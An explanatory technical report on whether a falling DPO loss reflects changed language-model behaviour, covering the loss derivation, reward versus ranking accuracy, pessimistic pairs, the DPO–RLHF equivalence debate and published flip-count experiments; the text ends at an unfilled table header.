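# Whether a Falling Preference-Optimisation Loss Means Changed Model Behaviour

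## How preference optimisation works and what its loss measures

Preference optimisation is a stage of training in which a language model learns from comparisons between answers. A person or another model marks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training adjusts the language model's parameters to fit many thousands of these judgements. This stage usually follows pretraining, where the model learns to predict text from a very large collection, and supervised fine-tuning, where it learns to imitate example answers. Developers use preference optimisation for qualities that are hard to write down as rules, such as helpfulness or tone.

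The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first trains a separate reward model to score answers, then uses reinforcement learning to raise the language model's score. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) replaced both steps with one loss, a number that training reduces, computed directly from the pairs. This method, DPO, spread quickly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) lists Zephyr, Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models that used it or a variant. It reports that leading models still rely on methods in this family, although several comparisons put reinforcement learning slightly ahead.

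The DPO loss is a narrow measure, only indirectly related to the text that users read, although a falling loss is the most visible sign that a run is making progress.

### From one pair to a loss

In one example, a prompt asks for the capital of Australia, the chosen answer is "Canberra." and the rejected answer is "Sydney." The model being trained, usually called the policy, produces text in tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each possible next token a probability that depends on all the text before it. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities. Instead of multiplying, software adds the natural logarithms of these probabilities, which gives the answer's log-probability in nats. If the policy gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.125 and the full stop after it 0.8, the whole answer has probability 0.10 and log-probability −2.30. If "Sydney." has probability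 0.60, its log-probability is −0.51. The policy margin is the log-probability of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected answer, here −1.79 nats. It is negative because the policy gives the rejected answer a higher probability.

Real answers run to hundreds of tokens, and each further token can only lower an answer's total log-probability. For Zephyr 7B β, an open chat model from 2023, Hugging Face's *Model Card for Zephyr 7B β* gives an average log-probability of −299 nats for chosen answers at the end of training, or roughly one chance in 10^130. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, note that chosen answers tend to be longer, which lowers their probability for reasons unrelated to quality. Dividing the log-probability by length removes this effect, but it is unclear how to sample text from the length-adjusted quantity.

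Turning judgements into a loss also requires an assumption about the judges. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, supposes that every answer y to a prompt has a hidden numerical reward r(y), and that

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(y₁)) / [exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂))] = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap counts: adding the same amount to the reward of every answer leaves all the predictions unchanged.

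RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

average reward − beta × KL(policy ‖ reference model).

The reference model is usually a frozen copy of the policy's starting point. The KL divergence is the average, over answers sampled from the policy, of the log of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. It grows as the policy moves away from the reference model. In this report, beta always means the coefficient of the KL penalty, though some papers use the letter for the inverse. According to Lambert's *Lecture 6*, a large beta keeps the policy close to the reference model, while a small one allows it to over-optimise.

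This objective has an exact solution. Write π(y) for the policy's probability of an answer and ref(y) for the reference model's. Dividing the objective by beta and reversing its sign turns the task into minimising the average of

log [ π(y) / (ref(y) × exp(r(y)/beta)) ].

The denominator does not sum to one over all answers, so it is not yet a probability distribution. Dividing it by its own sum, Z, makes it one, and the expression becomes a KL divergence plus a constant that the policy cannot affect. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when its two distributions match. The optimal policy is therefore

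π\*(y) = ref(y) × exp(r(y)/beta) / Z.

It takes the reference model's probabilities, multiplies each by a factor that grows with reward, and rescales. Computing Z would mean summing over every possible answer, which is far too expensive. Rafailov and colleagues avoided the sum by solving the equation for the reward:

r(y) = beta × log [π\*(y) / ref(y)] + beta × log Z.

Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt and so share the same Z. When this expression goes into the Bradley-Terry model, which depends only on the gap between two rewards, the Z terms cancel. What is left inside σ is beta times the difference between two log-ratios, one for each answer. Grouping the terms by model instead of by answer, as Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, do, gives the policy margin minus the reference margin, which is the same chosen-minus-rejected difference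 under the reference model. This number is the relative margin. DPO puts the trainable policy in place of the unknown optimum and minimises the negative log-probability of the recorded judgement:

loss = −log σ(beta × relative margin) = log(1 + exp(−beta × relative margin)).

The loss for a dataset is the average of the losses for its pairs. No term in it measures the KL divergence directly. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the constraint on this divergence is implicit in the use of the reference model.

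By the same algebra, the policy margin at the optimum equals the reward gap divided by beta, plus the reference margin. For the Australian pair, with a reference margin of −1.79 and a reward gap of 1, the optimal margin is +8.21 when beta is 0.1. When beta is 1, it is −0.79, so "Sydney." is still the more likely of the two answers.

The derivation assumes a policy flexible enough to represent the optimum. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives a counterexample with three possible answers and a policy that has a single adjustable parameter. DPO reversed the order of preference and left the policy with a lower average reward than before training. When each of the three pairings appeared equally often in the data, DPO raised the average reward, so the outcome depended on how often each comparison occurred. The example proves that this failure is possible, but not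 that it occurs in large language models, which have far more parameters.

### Where the loss starts and which way it pushes

In most runs, the policy starts as a copy of the reference model. This is the default in TRL, a widely used training library, where the trainer uses the initial policy as the reference unless the developer supplies another, according to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documentation. The policy margin and reference margin are then equal on every pair, so every relative margin is zero and the loss is log(1 + 1) = ln 2, about 0.693, regardless of beta, the model or the quality of the data. This is the loss from giving each response in a pair a 50% chance of being the preferred one. An example log from Thinking Machines, an AI company with its own training service, shows a DPO loss of 0.684 about 8% of the way through a run, only slightly below the starting value.

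The loss can exceed 0.693, the value for a coin toss, even when most pairs have a positive relative margin. Zephyr finished with a loss of 0.750 on held-out pairs, although 78% of them had a positive relative margin. The loss on a pair with a positive margin cannot fall below zero, while the loss on a pair with a negative margin grows almost linearly and without limit, so a minority of pairs with large negative margins can raise the average above 0.693. By then, Zephyr's loss on its training pairs had dropped to about 0.005.

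Differentiating the loss shows what a training step does. For each pair, gradient descent pushes the log-probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down, with a strength of

beta × σ(−beta × relative margin).

At the start of training, the σ factor is σ(0), or one half, so every pair gets the same weight, whether or not the reference model ranked it correctly. The factor approaches 1 as the relative margin becomes very negative and 0 as the margin becomes large and positive. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the language model to degenerate.

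Preference optimisation pushes the probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down, but it does not guarantee that each moves in that direction. The same parameters produce both answers, so lowering the probability of one can also lower that of the other. Hugging Face notes that in practice the margin typically widens because the rejected answer becomes less likely, not because the chosen one becomes more likely. *Surgical Post-Training* (2026) reports that in its DPO experiments on reasoning tasks, the log-ratio for chosen answers stopped growing late in training while the log-ratio for rejected answers dropped steeply.

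The loss also shows why the same documentation can describe beta as both a penalty for moving and the strength of the preference signal, though these sound like opposites. A larger beta makes each nat of relative margin count for more, so the policy reaches a given loss with a smaller margin. A pair's loss falls to 0.3 at a relative margin of about 10.5 nats when beta is 0.1, but at only 2.1 nats when beta is 0.5. Two runs with different betas can therefore have identical losses even though they changed the policy by very different amounts.

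Several related objectives alter one piece of this construction:

- IPO (identity preference optimisation) replaces the logistic curve with a squared error that pulls the relative margin towards a fixed target, 1/(2 × beta), so that a pair can overshoot.
- SimPO (simple preference optimisation) drops the reference model, averages log-probabilities over tokens instead of summing them, and asks for a set margin between the two answers.
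- KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation) needs no pairs, and learns from single answers that carry a label of desirable or undesirable.

Lambert considers the choice among such algorithms far less important than the starting model and the data.

### Where the pairs come from

In the original method, the reference model generates both answers and people then label them. This data is on-policy at first, because the answers come from the model being trained, but it becomes off-policy as training changes the model. Many developers instead reuse public datasets whose answers came from other models, so their data is off-policy from the first step. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues advise first fine-tuning the reference model on the chosen answers, to narrow the gap between the model and the data.

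The source of the answers has varied since. Lambert recounts that Tülu 3, in 2024, found it necessary to include some answers from the model being tuned. A year later, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 took their chosen answers from a large model, Qwen 3 32B, and their rejected answers from a very small one, Qwen 3 0.6B, on the theory that the contrast between the two answers matters more than where they came from. Online versions of DPO generate and label new answers during training.

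DPO evaluates the policy only on the stored answers, so how informative the loss is about the policy's behaviour depends on where the pairs came from. If the policy would almost never write either answer in a pair, a change in their relative probability is weak evidence about what it does write.

### From the relative margin to a decision

Eight easily confused quantities lie between the loss and a model's behaviour. The table lists them in order of distance from the loss and illustrates them with the Australian pair in a short, invented training run with beta at 0.1. Training raises the probability of "Canberra." from 0.10 to 0.20 and lowers that of "Sydney." from 0.60 to 0.50. The loss falls from 0.693 to 0.650.

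| Quantity | Meaning | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative margin | Policy margin minus reference margin | 0 | +0.88 |
| Reward accuracy | Share of pairs with a positive relative margin | Tie | Right |
| Policy margin | Log-probability of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected answer | −1.79 | −0.92 |
| Ranking accuracy | Share of pairs with a positive policy margin | Wrong | Wrong |
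| Probability of the chosen answer | The policy's probability for that exact text | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Sampled text | What the policy writes when it generates freely | "Canberra." 10% of the time | "Canberra." 20% of the time |
| Win rate | How often a judge prefers the policy's answers to a comparison model's | 50% | 55% |
| Decision in a task | The choice or action that follows, here the single most probable answer | "Sydney." | "Sydney." |

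The win rate compares the policy with its own starting point, for a judge who accepts only "Canberra." and splits ties evenly.

This pair counts as a success under reward accuracy but as a failure under ranking accuracy, because the policy still assigns the wrong answer two and a half times the probability of the right one. Chen and colleagues regard ranking accuracy as more important in practice, since users receive text sampled from the policy, not from its ratio to the reference model. They do not recommend it as a measure of quality, because a model could rank every stored pair correctly and still write poorly.

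Training software reports reward accuracy, which makes a model look better than ranking accuracy does. TRL logs reward accuracy as "rewards/accuracies" and the average relative margin multiplied by beta as "rewards/margins". Its standard metrics do not include ranking accuracy, but readers can calculate the average policy margin from the average log-probabilities in the logs. For Zephyr's held-out pairs, the final figures imply a beta of 0.1, an average relative margin of 38 nats, an average policy margin of 41 and an average reference margin of 2.7. These averages cannot show how many pairs the policy ranks correctly, because a few pairs with very large margins can dominate them.

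Papers sometimes compare one of these accuracies with the other. *AgenticGen* (2026), which describes a system for generating video advertisements, reports that DPO raised average preference accuracy from 50.2% to 57.4%. The figure after DPO is a reward accuracy, but the figure for the supervised baseline is a ranking accuracy, based on the probability of each answer. Reward accuracy would not work for the baseline, because a model measured against itself has only ties. But the seven-point difference does not show how many more pairs the trained policy ranks correctly by its own probabilities.

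The example makes the link between an answer's probability and sampled text look stronger than it generally is, because a one-word answer's probability is how often the policy samples it. When the chosen answer has a log-probability of −299 nats, the policy will never reproduce it word for word, and its probability is at best an indirect sign of what the policy writes instead.

### What has to move when the loss falls

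For a single pair and a frozen reference model, the loss falls if and only if the relative margin rises. The policy margin rises by the same number of nats, because the reference margin is constant. The policy margin can rise without changing sign, so ranking accuracy may not improve. If the reference model ranked the pair correctly, the policy also does so whenever the loss is below 0.693. If the reference model ranked the pair incorrectly, the policy ranks it correctly only once the relative margin exceeds the size of the reference model's negative margin.

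Averaging over a dataset weakens even these links. Take two pairs whose relative margins, multiplied by beta, are −4 and +10, and suppose training moves them to −1 and +5. The average loss falls from 2.01 to 0.66, yet the average relative margin has shrunk and reward accuracy is still one half. A low enough loss does guarantee high reward accuracy, because every pair without a positive relative margin has a loss of at least 0.693. The share of such pairs therefore cannot exceed the average loss divided by 0.693. At a loss of 0.5 that limit is a weak 72%, but at Zephyr's training loss of 0.005 it is below 1%. Ranking accuracy has no such guarantee unless the size of the reference model's errors is known.

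The loss can fall even when the chosen answer becomes less likely. If the probability of the correct, chosen answer "Canberra." drops from 0.10 to 0.08 while that of the rejected answer "Sydney." drops from 0.60 to 0.30, the loss falls to 0.670. The lost probability has gone to other answers, about which the pair contains no information. Sampled text, win rate and decisions depend on the probabilities of all possible answers, so experiments are needed to find out how they relate to the loss.

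The connection between loss and behaviour can be loose in tool-using agents, which act by calling software functions. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) tests 16 DPO configurations on tau2-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. One configuration improved results in the airline, retail and banking tasks, while another overfitted and reduced the banking score to 0.01. The margin was a poor guide to which checkpoint to keep, because it can be large even when training has suppressed actions the agent previously got right. Checking whether correct actions had become more probable than under the reference model was more informative than either the margin or the accuracy.

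## How the loss can fall while the wrong answer stays ahead

A reference model often gives the rejected answer a higher probability than the chosen one. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, call such pairs pessimistic. They found that about 45% of the roughly 61,000 training pairs in UltraFeedback, a public dataset, were pessimistic even under a Llama 3 8B model already trained on preferences with SimPO. On a pessimistic pair, DPO can reduce the loss by almost nine-tenths and still leave the rejected answer much more probable than the chosen one.

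### The loss at which a ranking changes

Let c be the number of nats by which the reference model favours the rejected answer, so that the reference margin is −c. Chen and colleagues proved that the policy ranks the pair correctly if and only if

loss ≤ log(1 + exp(−beta × c)).

The proof is short. With a reference margin of −c, the relative margin is the policy margin plus c, and the loss on the pair is

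loss = log(1 + exp(−beta × (policy margin + c))).

Since beta is positive and c is fixed, the loss falls as the policy margin rises. When the margin is zero, the two answers are equally probable and the loss equals log(1 + exp(−beta × c)). The loss is at or below that value exactly when the margin is zero or higher. Chen and colleagues count a tie as a correct ranking.

The table shows how a pair with c = 50 and beta = 0.1 changes as training raises its policy margin. A gap of 50 nats is not unusual for long answers. Yang and colleagues measured reference margins with a standard deviation of 46.7 nats for Llama 3 8B Instruct on a version of UltraFeedback. The gradient weight is the factor σ(−beta × relative margin) from the DPO gradient.

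| Policy margin | Relative margin | Loss | Gradient weight | More probable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 | Rejected |
| −25 | 25 | 0.079 | 0.076 | Rejected |
| −10 | 40 | 0.018 | 0.018 | Rejected |
| 0 | 50 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 | Tie |
| +10 | 60 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | Chosen |

By the second row the loss has fallen by 89%, but the policy margin has moved only halfway to zero. The rejected answer is still 25 nats ahead, which makes it about 70 billion times as probable as the chosen one.

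The loss at which the same pair becomes correct depends on beta, but the policy margin always has to rise by 50 nats. That loss is 0.474 with beta at 0.01 and about 10^−11 with beta at 0.5.

Under the theorem, the share of misranked pairs that an average loss allows also depends on how large c can be. Zephyr's final training loss was about 0.005, at a beta of 0.1. Any misranked pair with c no greater than 20 has a loss above 0.127, so such pairs can make up at most 4% of the dataset. If c can be as large as 50, a misranked pair may have a loss of only 0.0067, and the limit rises to about 75%. A loss that has fallen by more than 99% is therefore compatible with a large majority of pairs being misranked, though it does not show that they are.

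### Why progress slows before the ranking is correct

The gradient weight in the table shrinks long before the ranking changes. Yuan and colleagues call this premature satisfaction. On a pessimistic pair, the training signal fades once the policy does better than the reference model, even if the policy still favours the rejected answer. In their example, beta is 1, the reference margin is −3 and the policy margin is −1. The relative margin is +2, so the weight is σ(−2), or 0.119, less than a quarter of its starting value. But the policy still gives the rejected answer 2.7 times the probability of the chosen one. If the weight depended on the policy margin alone, it would be 0.731.

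The weight does not depend on where a pair started. At beta 0.1, a pair that has moved from −50 to −25 has the same weight as one that has moved from +10 to +35, although only the first still needs correcting. Yuan and colleagues propose a modified loss, HyPO, which replaces any negative reference margin with zero. In their example, this restores the weight to 0.731.

A simplified calculation shows how much the shrinking gradient weight could delay a correction. Suppose each training step raises the policy margin in proportion to the gradient weight, and other pairs have no effect. For the pair with c = 50, the second 25 nats would then take about ten times as many steps as the first 25. In a real model, all pairs share the same parameters, so training on other pairs can speed up the correction or undo it.

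Yang and colleagues use the term "undesirable solution space" for the policies with this problem, whose margin on a pair is negative but higher than the reference margin. For the pair with c = 50, the space covers all policy margins between −50 and 0. They argue that training can get stuck there while the loss still falls, because the gradient weakens as the margin approaches zero.

Their proof shows that the training signal weakens, but not that the policy gets trapped. At a policy margin of zero the weight is still 0.0067, so updates continue to favour the chosen answer. A policy that moves gradually from a margin of −50 to a positive one also has to cross the whole region, so one found there halfway through training may be stuck or may still be on its way.

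Yang and colleagues also offer a geometric argument. As beta grows without limit, the DPO loss divided by beta approaches

max(0, reference margin − policy margin).

This is a hinge loss, which drops to zero once the policy margin reaches a target. The target is the reference margin, which is negative for a pessimistic pair, so a policy can meet it while preferring the rejected answer. At the values of beta that developers use, however, the loss has no flat section, so some pressure to raise the margin always remains.

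### Where perfect training would stop

A slow correction matters less if longer training would eventually complete it. Whether it would depends on how strongly people prefer the chosen answer. Let a be the share of raters who prefer it, and suppose that the dataset records their judgements in those proportions. Writing z for beta times the relative margin, the average loss on the pair is

−a × log σ(z) − (1 − a) × log σ(−z).

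The derivative of this expression with respect to z is σ(z) − a. The loss is lowest where σ(z) = a, which means z = log(a/(1 − a)). Dividing by beta and adding the reference margin gives the ideal result:

policy margin = reference margin + (1/beta) × log(a/(1 − a)).

Chen and colleagues derive this formula for both DPO and RLHF, assuming that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the policy is flexible enough to reach the optimum.

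With beta at 0.1 and three-quarters of raters preferring the chosen answer, the log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected answers shifts in the chosen answer's favour by (1/0.1) × log 3, or about 11 nats. A pair that starts at −20 therefore ends at about −9, where the rejected answer is still about 8,000 times as probable as the chosen one. The loss has then reached its minimum of 0.562, so further training cannot lower it.

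The ideal policy ranks a pair correctly only if a exceeds σ(beta × c). The loss threshold, log(1 + exp(−beta × c)), equals −log σ(beta × c), so it is also the negative logarithm of the required share of raters.

| c, in nats | Loss threshold, beta = 0.1 | Raters needed, beta = 0.1 | Raters needed, beta = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.474 | 62% | 51% |
| 10 | 0.313 | 73% | 52% |
| 20 | 0.127 | 88% | 55% |
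| 50 | 0.0067 | 99.3% | 62% |

Chen and colleagues use the formula to define an idealised ranking accuracy, the share of pairs for which

reference margin + (1/beta) × log(a/(1 − a)) > 0.

The ranking accuracy that perfect training would produce is a fairer standard than 100%. Calculating it requires a, the share of raters who prefer the chosen answer, but most preference datasets have one rater per pair or publish only the majority verdict. When raters are unanimous, a = 1 and the ideal margin is infinite. Chen and colleagues therefore replace 1 with a number slightly below it, and the choice of number can change the result. At beta 0.1, a value of 0.99 gives a gain of 46 nats and a value of 0.999 gives 69, so for a pair with c = 50, perfect training would put the preferred answer ahead only with the higher value.

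A loss close to its minimum guarantees that reward accuracy is close to its best possible value. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the shortfall in reward accuracy is at most the square root of twice the excess loss, which is the loss minus its lowest achievable value. That lowest value is well above zero when raters disagree. An excess of 0.005 puts reward accuracy within 10 percentage points of the best possible. Wills and colleagues caution that the guarantee does not extend to ranking accuracy.

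A pair that stays in the wrong order is therefore not always a sign of a fault. The KL penalty is meant to stop moderate preferences from overriding the reference model, and RLHF with the same beta ends at the same margin. Yang and colleagues accept that RLHF also leaves some pairs in the wrong order, and describe this as the optimal trade-off between reward and the penalty. A developer who wants a different trade-off can lower beta. With beta at 0.01, the pair that started at −20 would end at about +90, but the policy could also move much further from the reference model on everything else.

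The reference model may also be right to disagree with a label. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that HyPO then pushes the policy hard towards the mistaken label. Chen and colleagues observed that the pairs hardest to correct were substantially longer than the easy ones, and a long answer can have a low probability simply because there are many ways to phrase it. For example, a policy might spread a probability of 0.6 evenly over 1,000 phrasings of a good answer and give 0.4 to one short, poor answer. Each good phrasing then has a probability of 0.0006, so the policy misranks every pair that compares one of them with the poor answer, even though it writes a good answer 60% of the time.

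These defences are weaker when raters nearly all agree. Suppose 99% of them prefer a safe reply to a dangerous one, and the reference model favours the dangerous reply by 50 nats. At beta 0.1, perfect training still leaves the dangerous reply about 57 times as probable as the safe one, which few developers would want even though it is what the objective specifies.

### Whether DPO matches RLHF only for some reference models

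Rafailov and colleagues presented DPO as a simpler way to optimise the same objective as RLHF. Yang and colleagues argue that the two are equivalent only if every pair satisfies

reference margin > −(reward gap)/beta.

The condition holds exactly when the RLHF optimum ranks the pair correctly. They say that when the condition fails, RLHF settles on a zero or negative margin while DPO keeps increasing the margin, so the two methods have different objectives.

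With labels in their true proportions, this conclusion does not follow. The derivation above gave DPO and RLHF the same optimum without using the sign of the policy margin or the reference margin. In support of this, Wills and colleagues show that if beta times the relative margin can be any function, the average loss is lowest when that function equals the log-odds of the preference, log(a/(1 − a)). *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* also proves that DPO finds the RLHF policy whenever the model being trained can express the true reward. That condition concerns the model's flexibility, and it can hold even when the reference model ranks many pairs wrongly.

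In their main text, Yang and colleagues call the condition essential to the derivation of DPO, but in an appendix they explain that the algebra holds whatever the sign of the margin. They say there that the condition is needed instead because DPO's optimum is an infinite margin, whereas the RLHF optimum can be a negative one. But an infinite margin is DPO's optimum only when every recorded label for a pair favours the same answer, and in that case it is the optimum however good or bad the reference model is.

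The proof uses the labels in two different ways. To show that the methods agree when the condition holds, it uses the Bradley-Terry probabilities, which assume labels in their true proportions. To show that they disagree when the condition fails, it starts from the RLHF optimum and makes the chosen answer slightly more probable, which lowers the DPO loss. This step leaves out the labels from raters who preferred the other answer. It also doesn't depend on the condition failing, so it would show disagreement even on pairs that meet the condition, which contradicts the other half of the proof.

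Suppose two pairs have reference margins of −20 and +20, and 75% of raters prefer the chosen answer in each. At beta 0.1, only the second pair meets the condition. RLHF raises both policy margins by 11 nats. The table shows how the DPO loss changes if training adds another 10 nats to either margin.

| Labels in the loss | Loss at the RLHF optimum | Loss 10 nats higher |
|---|---|---|
| True proportions, 75% to 25% | 0.562 | 0.640 |
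| Chosen answer only | 0.288 | 0.116 |

The figures are the same for both pairs. With true proportions, the extra 10 nats raise the loss, so DPO stops where RLHF does, but with a single label they lower it, so DPO continues. The reference margin does not affect either outcome. A later derivation in the same appendix does not impose the condition, yet it gives DPO's optimal margin as the reference margin plus the reward gap divided by beta, which is the RLHF optimum.

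Yang and colleagues report that 45.5% of pairs break their condition for Llama 3 8B Instruct at beta 0.1. This is close to a simple count of pessimistic pairs, because the reward gap divided by beta averaged only 0.20 nats, while the reference margins had a spread of 46.7 nats. For three reference models that they had trained on rejected answers, the share of pairs that broke the condition was at most 0.3 percentage points below the share with a negative reference margin. An average of 0.20 nats implies a reward gap of 0.02, or a preference of 50.5% to 49.5% under the Bradley-Terry model. Labelled pairs are probably not that evenly matched, so the reward scores may be on a different scale from the one the formula requires. If 75% of raters agreed on each pair, the reward gap divided by beta would be 11 nats and fewer pairs would break the condition.

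Even with these objections, a pair can remain in the wrong order while the loss falls. To address this, Yang and colleagues propose constrained preference optimisation (CPO), which adds a term to the RLHF objective to reward a larger policy margin. A developer may well prefer the resulting optimum, but it is the optimum of a new objective and does not restore an equivalence that DPO had lost.

DPO and RLHF can still differ for other reasons. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) attribute the gap to limits on what the reward model and the policy can represent, and to limited data. Either method can perform better, depending on which model is too restricted. They also construct a sparse-reward case in which RLHF needs far fewer samples than DPO to recover an effective reward model.

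The preferences may not fit any set of rewards. If 75% of raters prefer A to B and 75% prefer B to C, the Bradley-Terry model requires 90% to prefer A to C. If only 75% do, no set of rewards reproduces all three figures, even though the order A, B, C is consistent. Wills and colleagues prove that a larger model cannot remove this error. The error means that the ideal margins above cannot hold for every pair at once, and it also affects RLHF if the reward model uses Bradley-Terry.

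### How a single label changes the optimum

Most datasets hold one label per pair, so ordinary DPO training is closer to the second row of the last table than to the first. The loss on such a pair keeps falling as the margin grows and never reaches a minimum. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) describes the mistake behind this, which is to treat one recorded comparison as proof that everyone prefers the chosen answer. That assumption implies an infinite reward gap, so the optimal policy gives the rejected answer zero probability, however large beta is.

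The objection goes back to Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) recounts their point that DPO, by removing the separate reward model, loses an important source of regularisation, which limits how closely training fits the data. A fully flexible reward model trained on the same single labels would also drift towards infinite gaps. In practice, RLHF can train a reward model that stops short of this and then apply the KL penalty to its finite scores. Yang and colleagues' comparison is less even, because it gives RLHF the true reward and DPO only the labels.

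Chen and colleagues make a related distinction between a preference that everyone shares and a single rater's verdict, which is only a rough estimate of *a*. Similar pairs can improve the estimate. If raters disagree about many comparable prompts in a dataset, a model that treats those prompts alike is in effect learning from mixed labels, which keeps its margins finite. A model that memorises each pair separately loses this limit on its margins.

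If each pair has a single label, the labels do not contradict one another, and the model is flexible enough, the model eventually ranks every pair correctly as the loss approaches zero, including the pessimistic pairs. A model can therefore finish in the undesirable solution space only if training stops early. This is normal, since developers often train for a single pass through the data or keep the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out pairs. Chen and colleagues likewise conclude that real training ends far from the theoretical optimum.

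When a method stops margins from growing without limit, a pair can again stay wrong at the optimum. One such method, cDPO, assumes that each label has a fixed chance ε of being incorrect. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) lists its gradient, which reaches zero when σ(beta × relative margin) equals 1 − ε. With ε at 0.1 and beta at 0.1, this happens at a relative margin of about 22 nats. A pair with c = 20 therefore ends with the correct answer about 2 nats ahead, while a pair with c = 50 ends with it about 28 nats behind.

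IPO, which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues designed to avoid the problem, sets a finite target for the relative margin, which is 5 nats at beta 0.1. Chen and colleagues prove that if the reference model favours the rejected answer by more than this target, a policy with zero IPO loss must rank the pair wrongly. The pair with c = 50 would reach zero loss at a policy margin of −45 nats.

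## What happens to rankings of fixed answers during training

The loss can fall while wrongly ranked pairs stay wrongly ranked, but only experiments can show how often this happens. Chen and colleagues made the first systematic measurement in 2024 by counting flips. A flip is a change in which of two fixed answers is more probable under the policy.

### Flips during a training run

Chen and colleagues trained three open models, GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B, on HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose between two chatbot replies. Each model went through supervised fine-tuning and then DPO, three times with different random seeds. Training ran for five passes through the data for GPT-2 and Pythia, and one for Llama 2. The researchers then sorted 1,000 randomly chosen training pairs by whether the reference model ranked each pair correctly and whether the current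 policy did.

In the Pythia run that the paper describes in detail, the loss fell steadily for every group of pairs except those whose ranking went from right to wrong. Fewer than 10% of the initially wrong pairs had become right by the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out pairs, where a developer would normally stop. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only much later, when the held-out loss was already rising. Rankings also rarely flipped in the other two models and with the other seeds.

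Pythia 2.8B ranked 46.6% of HH-RLHF training pairs correctly before any fine-tuning, and Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuning models on chosen answers barely changes their ranking accuracy. So about 53 of every 100 pairs were ranked wrongly when DPO began, and DPO corrected at most about five of them. The net gain was smaller because other pairs went from right to wrong. Most of the pairs that the policy ranked correctly at its best checkpoint were ones the reference model had already ranked correctly, as the threshold theorem would suggest.

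Noisy labels explain some of the remaining errors. HH-RLHF records a single verdict per pair. If three-quarters of people share the majority view on a typical pair, a policy that always ranks the majority's choice first will match only 75% of the labels, so some "wrong" pairs should not be corrected. But a policy that starts out matching 47% of the labels has to correct more than half of its wrong pairs to reach 75%, so this much noise cannot account for a correction rate below 10%.

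Answer length is a weaker objection to flip counts than to a single accuracy figure, because the lengths stay fixed during training and a flip can only come from a change in the model. A large difference in length may still make flips rarer, since it often produces a large initial gap.

The main weakness of the evidence is that all nine runs used one dataset, whose replies came from Anthropic's models rather than the models in training. Chen and colleagues expect the result to hold for other datasets on theoretical grounds, but say they did not test this. The flip rate also depends on the choice of beta.

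### Ranking accuracy of released models

Chen and colleagues also tested released open models on six preference datasets, using 1,000 examples from each. Preference-trained models such as Llama 2 7B Chat, Gemma 7B IT and Zephyr mostly had ranking accuracies below 60%. The table compares two DPO-trained models with their versions before DPO, and with GPT-2, which had no preference training. The whole-answer figures use total log-probability, and the per-token figures divide it by length. The Alpaca Farm dataset has several human verdicts for each pair.

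| Model | HH-RLHF, whole answer | HH-RLHF, per token | Alpaca Farm, whole answer | Alpaca Farm, per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46.0% | 49.9% | 40.2% | 50.2% |
| Tülu 2 7B before DPO | 46.7% | 51.8% | 41.9% | 53.2% |
| Tülu 2 7B after DPO | 46.1% | 51.4% | 42.1% | 53.4% |
| Zephyr 7B before DPO | 46.2% | 49.5% | 41.5% | 54.5% |
| Zephyr 7B after DPO | 46.5% | 50.9% | 42.1% | 54.3% |

DPO changed each of these figures by at most 1.4 percentage points. A figure based on 1,000 pairs has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the table shows no clear improvement.

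The whole-answer figures are a poor measure of the models themselves. On the HH-RLHF test pairs, all 14 models in the published results scored between 45.5% and 46.7%. On Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset of Reddit replies, they scored between 23.1% and 24.8%. GPT-2 scored about the same as far larger and newer models, so the figures probably reflect a property of the answers, most likely that the chosen ones are longer. Dividing by length raises the Reddit figures to between 41% and 45% and brings those in the table close to 50%, but this does not show that the models have learned the rankings.

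High scores can also come from the dataset. Zephyr scored 95.1% per token on the Synthetic Instruct GPT-J Pairwise dataset, but its starting model had already scored 94.3%, and GPT-2 scored 81.5%.

The survey is weaker evidence about training than the flip experiments, because most of the models were trained on other pairs or on data that their developers never documented. Zephyr is a partial exception, since its DPO data came from UltraFeedback. On UltraFeedback, Chen and colleagues counted an example as correct only if the model put all four answers in the right order, which a random ordering achieves 4.2% of the time. Zephyr's per-token score rose from 2.7% to 3.5% with DPO. This test is strict, since a single swap makes the whole example wrong, and its scores cannot be compared with accuracy on pairs.

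### How far the models fall short of the ideal

Chen and colleagues also compared the ranking accuracy of four models with the idealised ranking accuracy, which perfect training would produce. They used Alpaca Farm because its individual votes let them estimate how many people prefer each answer. Since they did not know beta for every model, they calculated the ideal at five values of beta between 0.01 and 10, and the table uses the median result.

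| Model | Per token: actual | Per token: ideal | Gap in points | Whole answer: actual | Whole answer: ideal | Gap in points |
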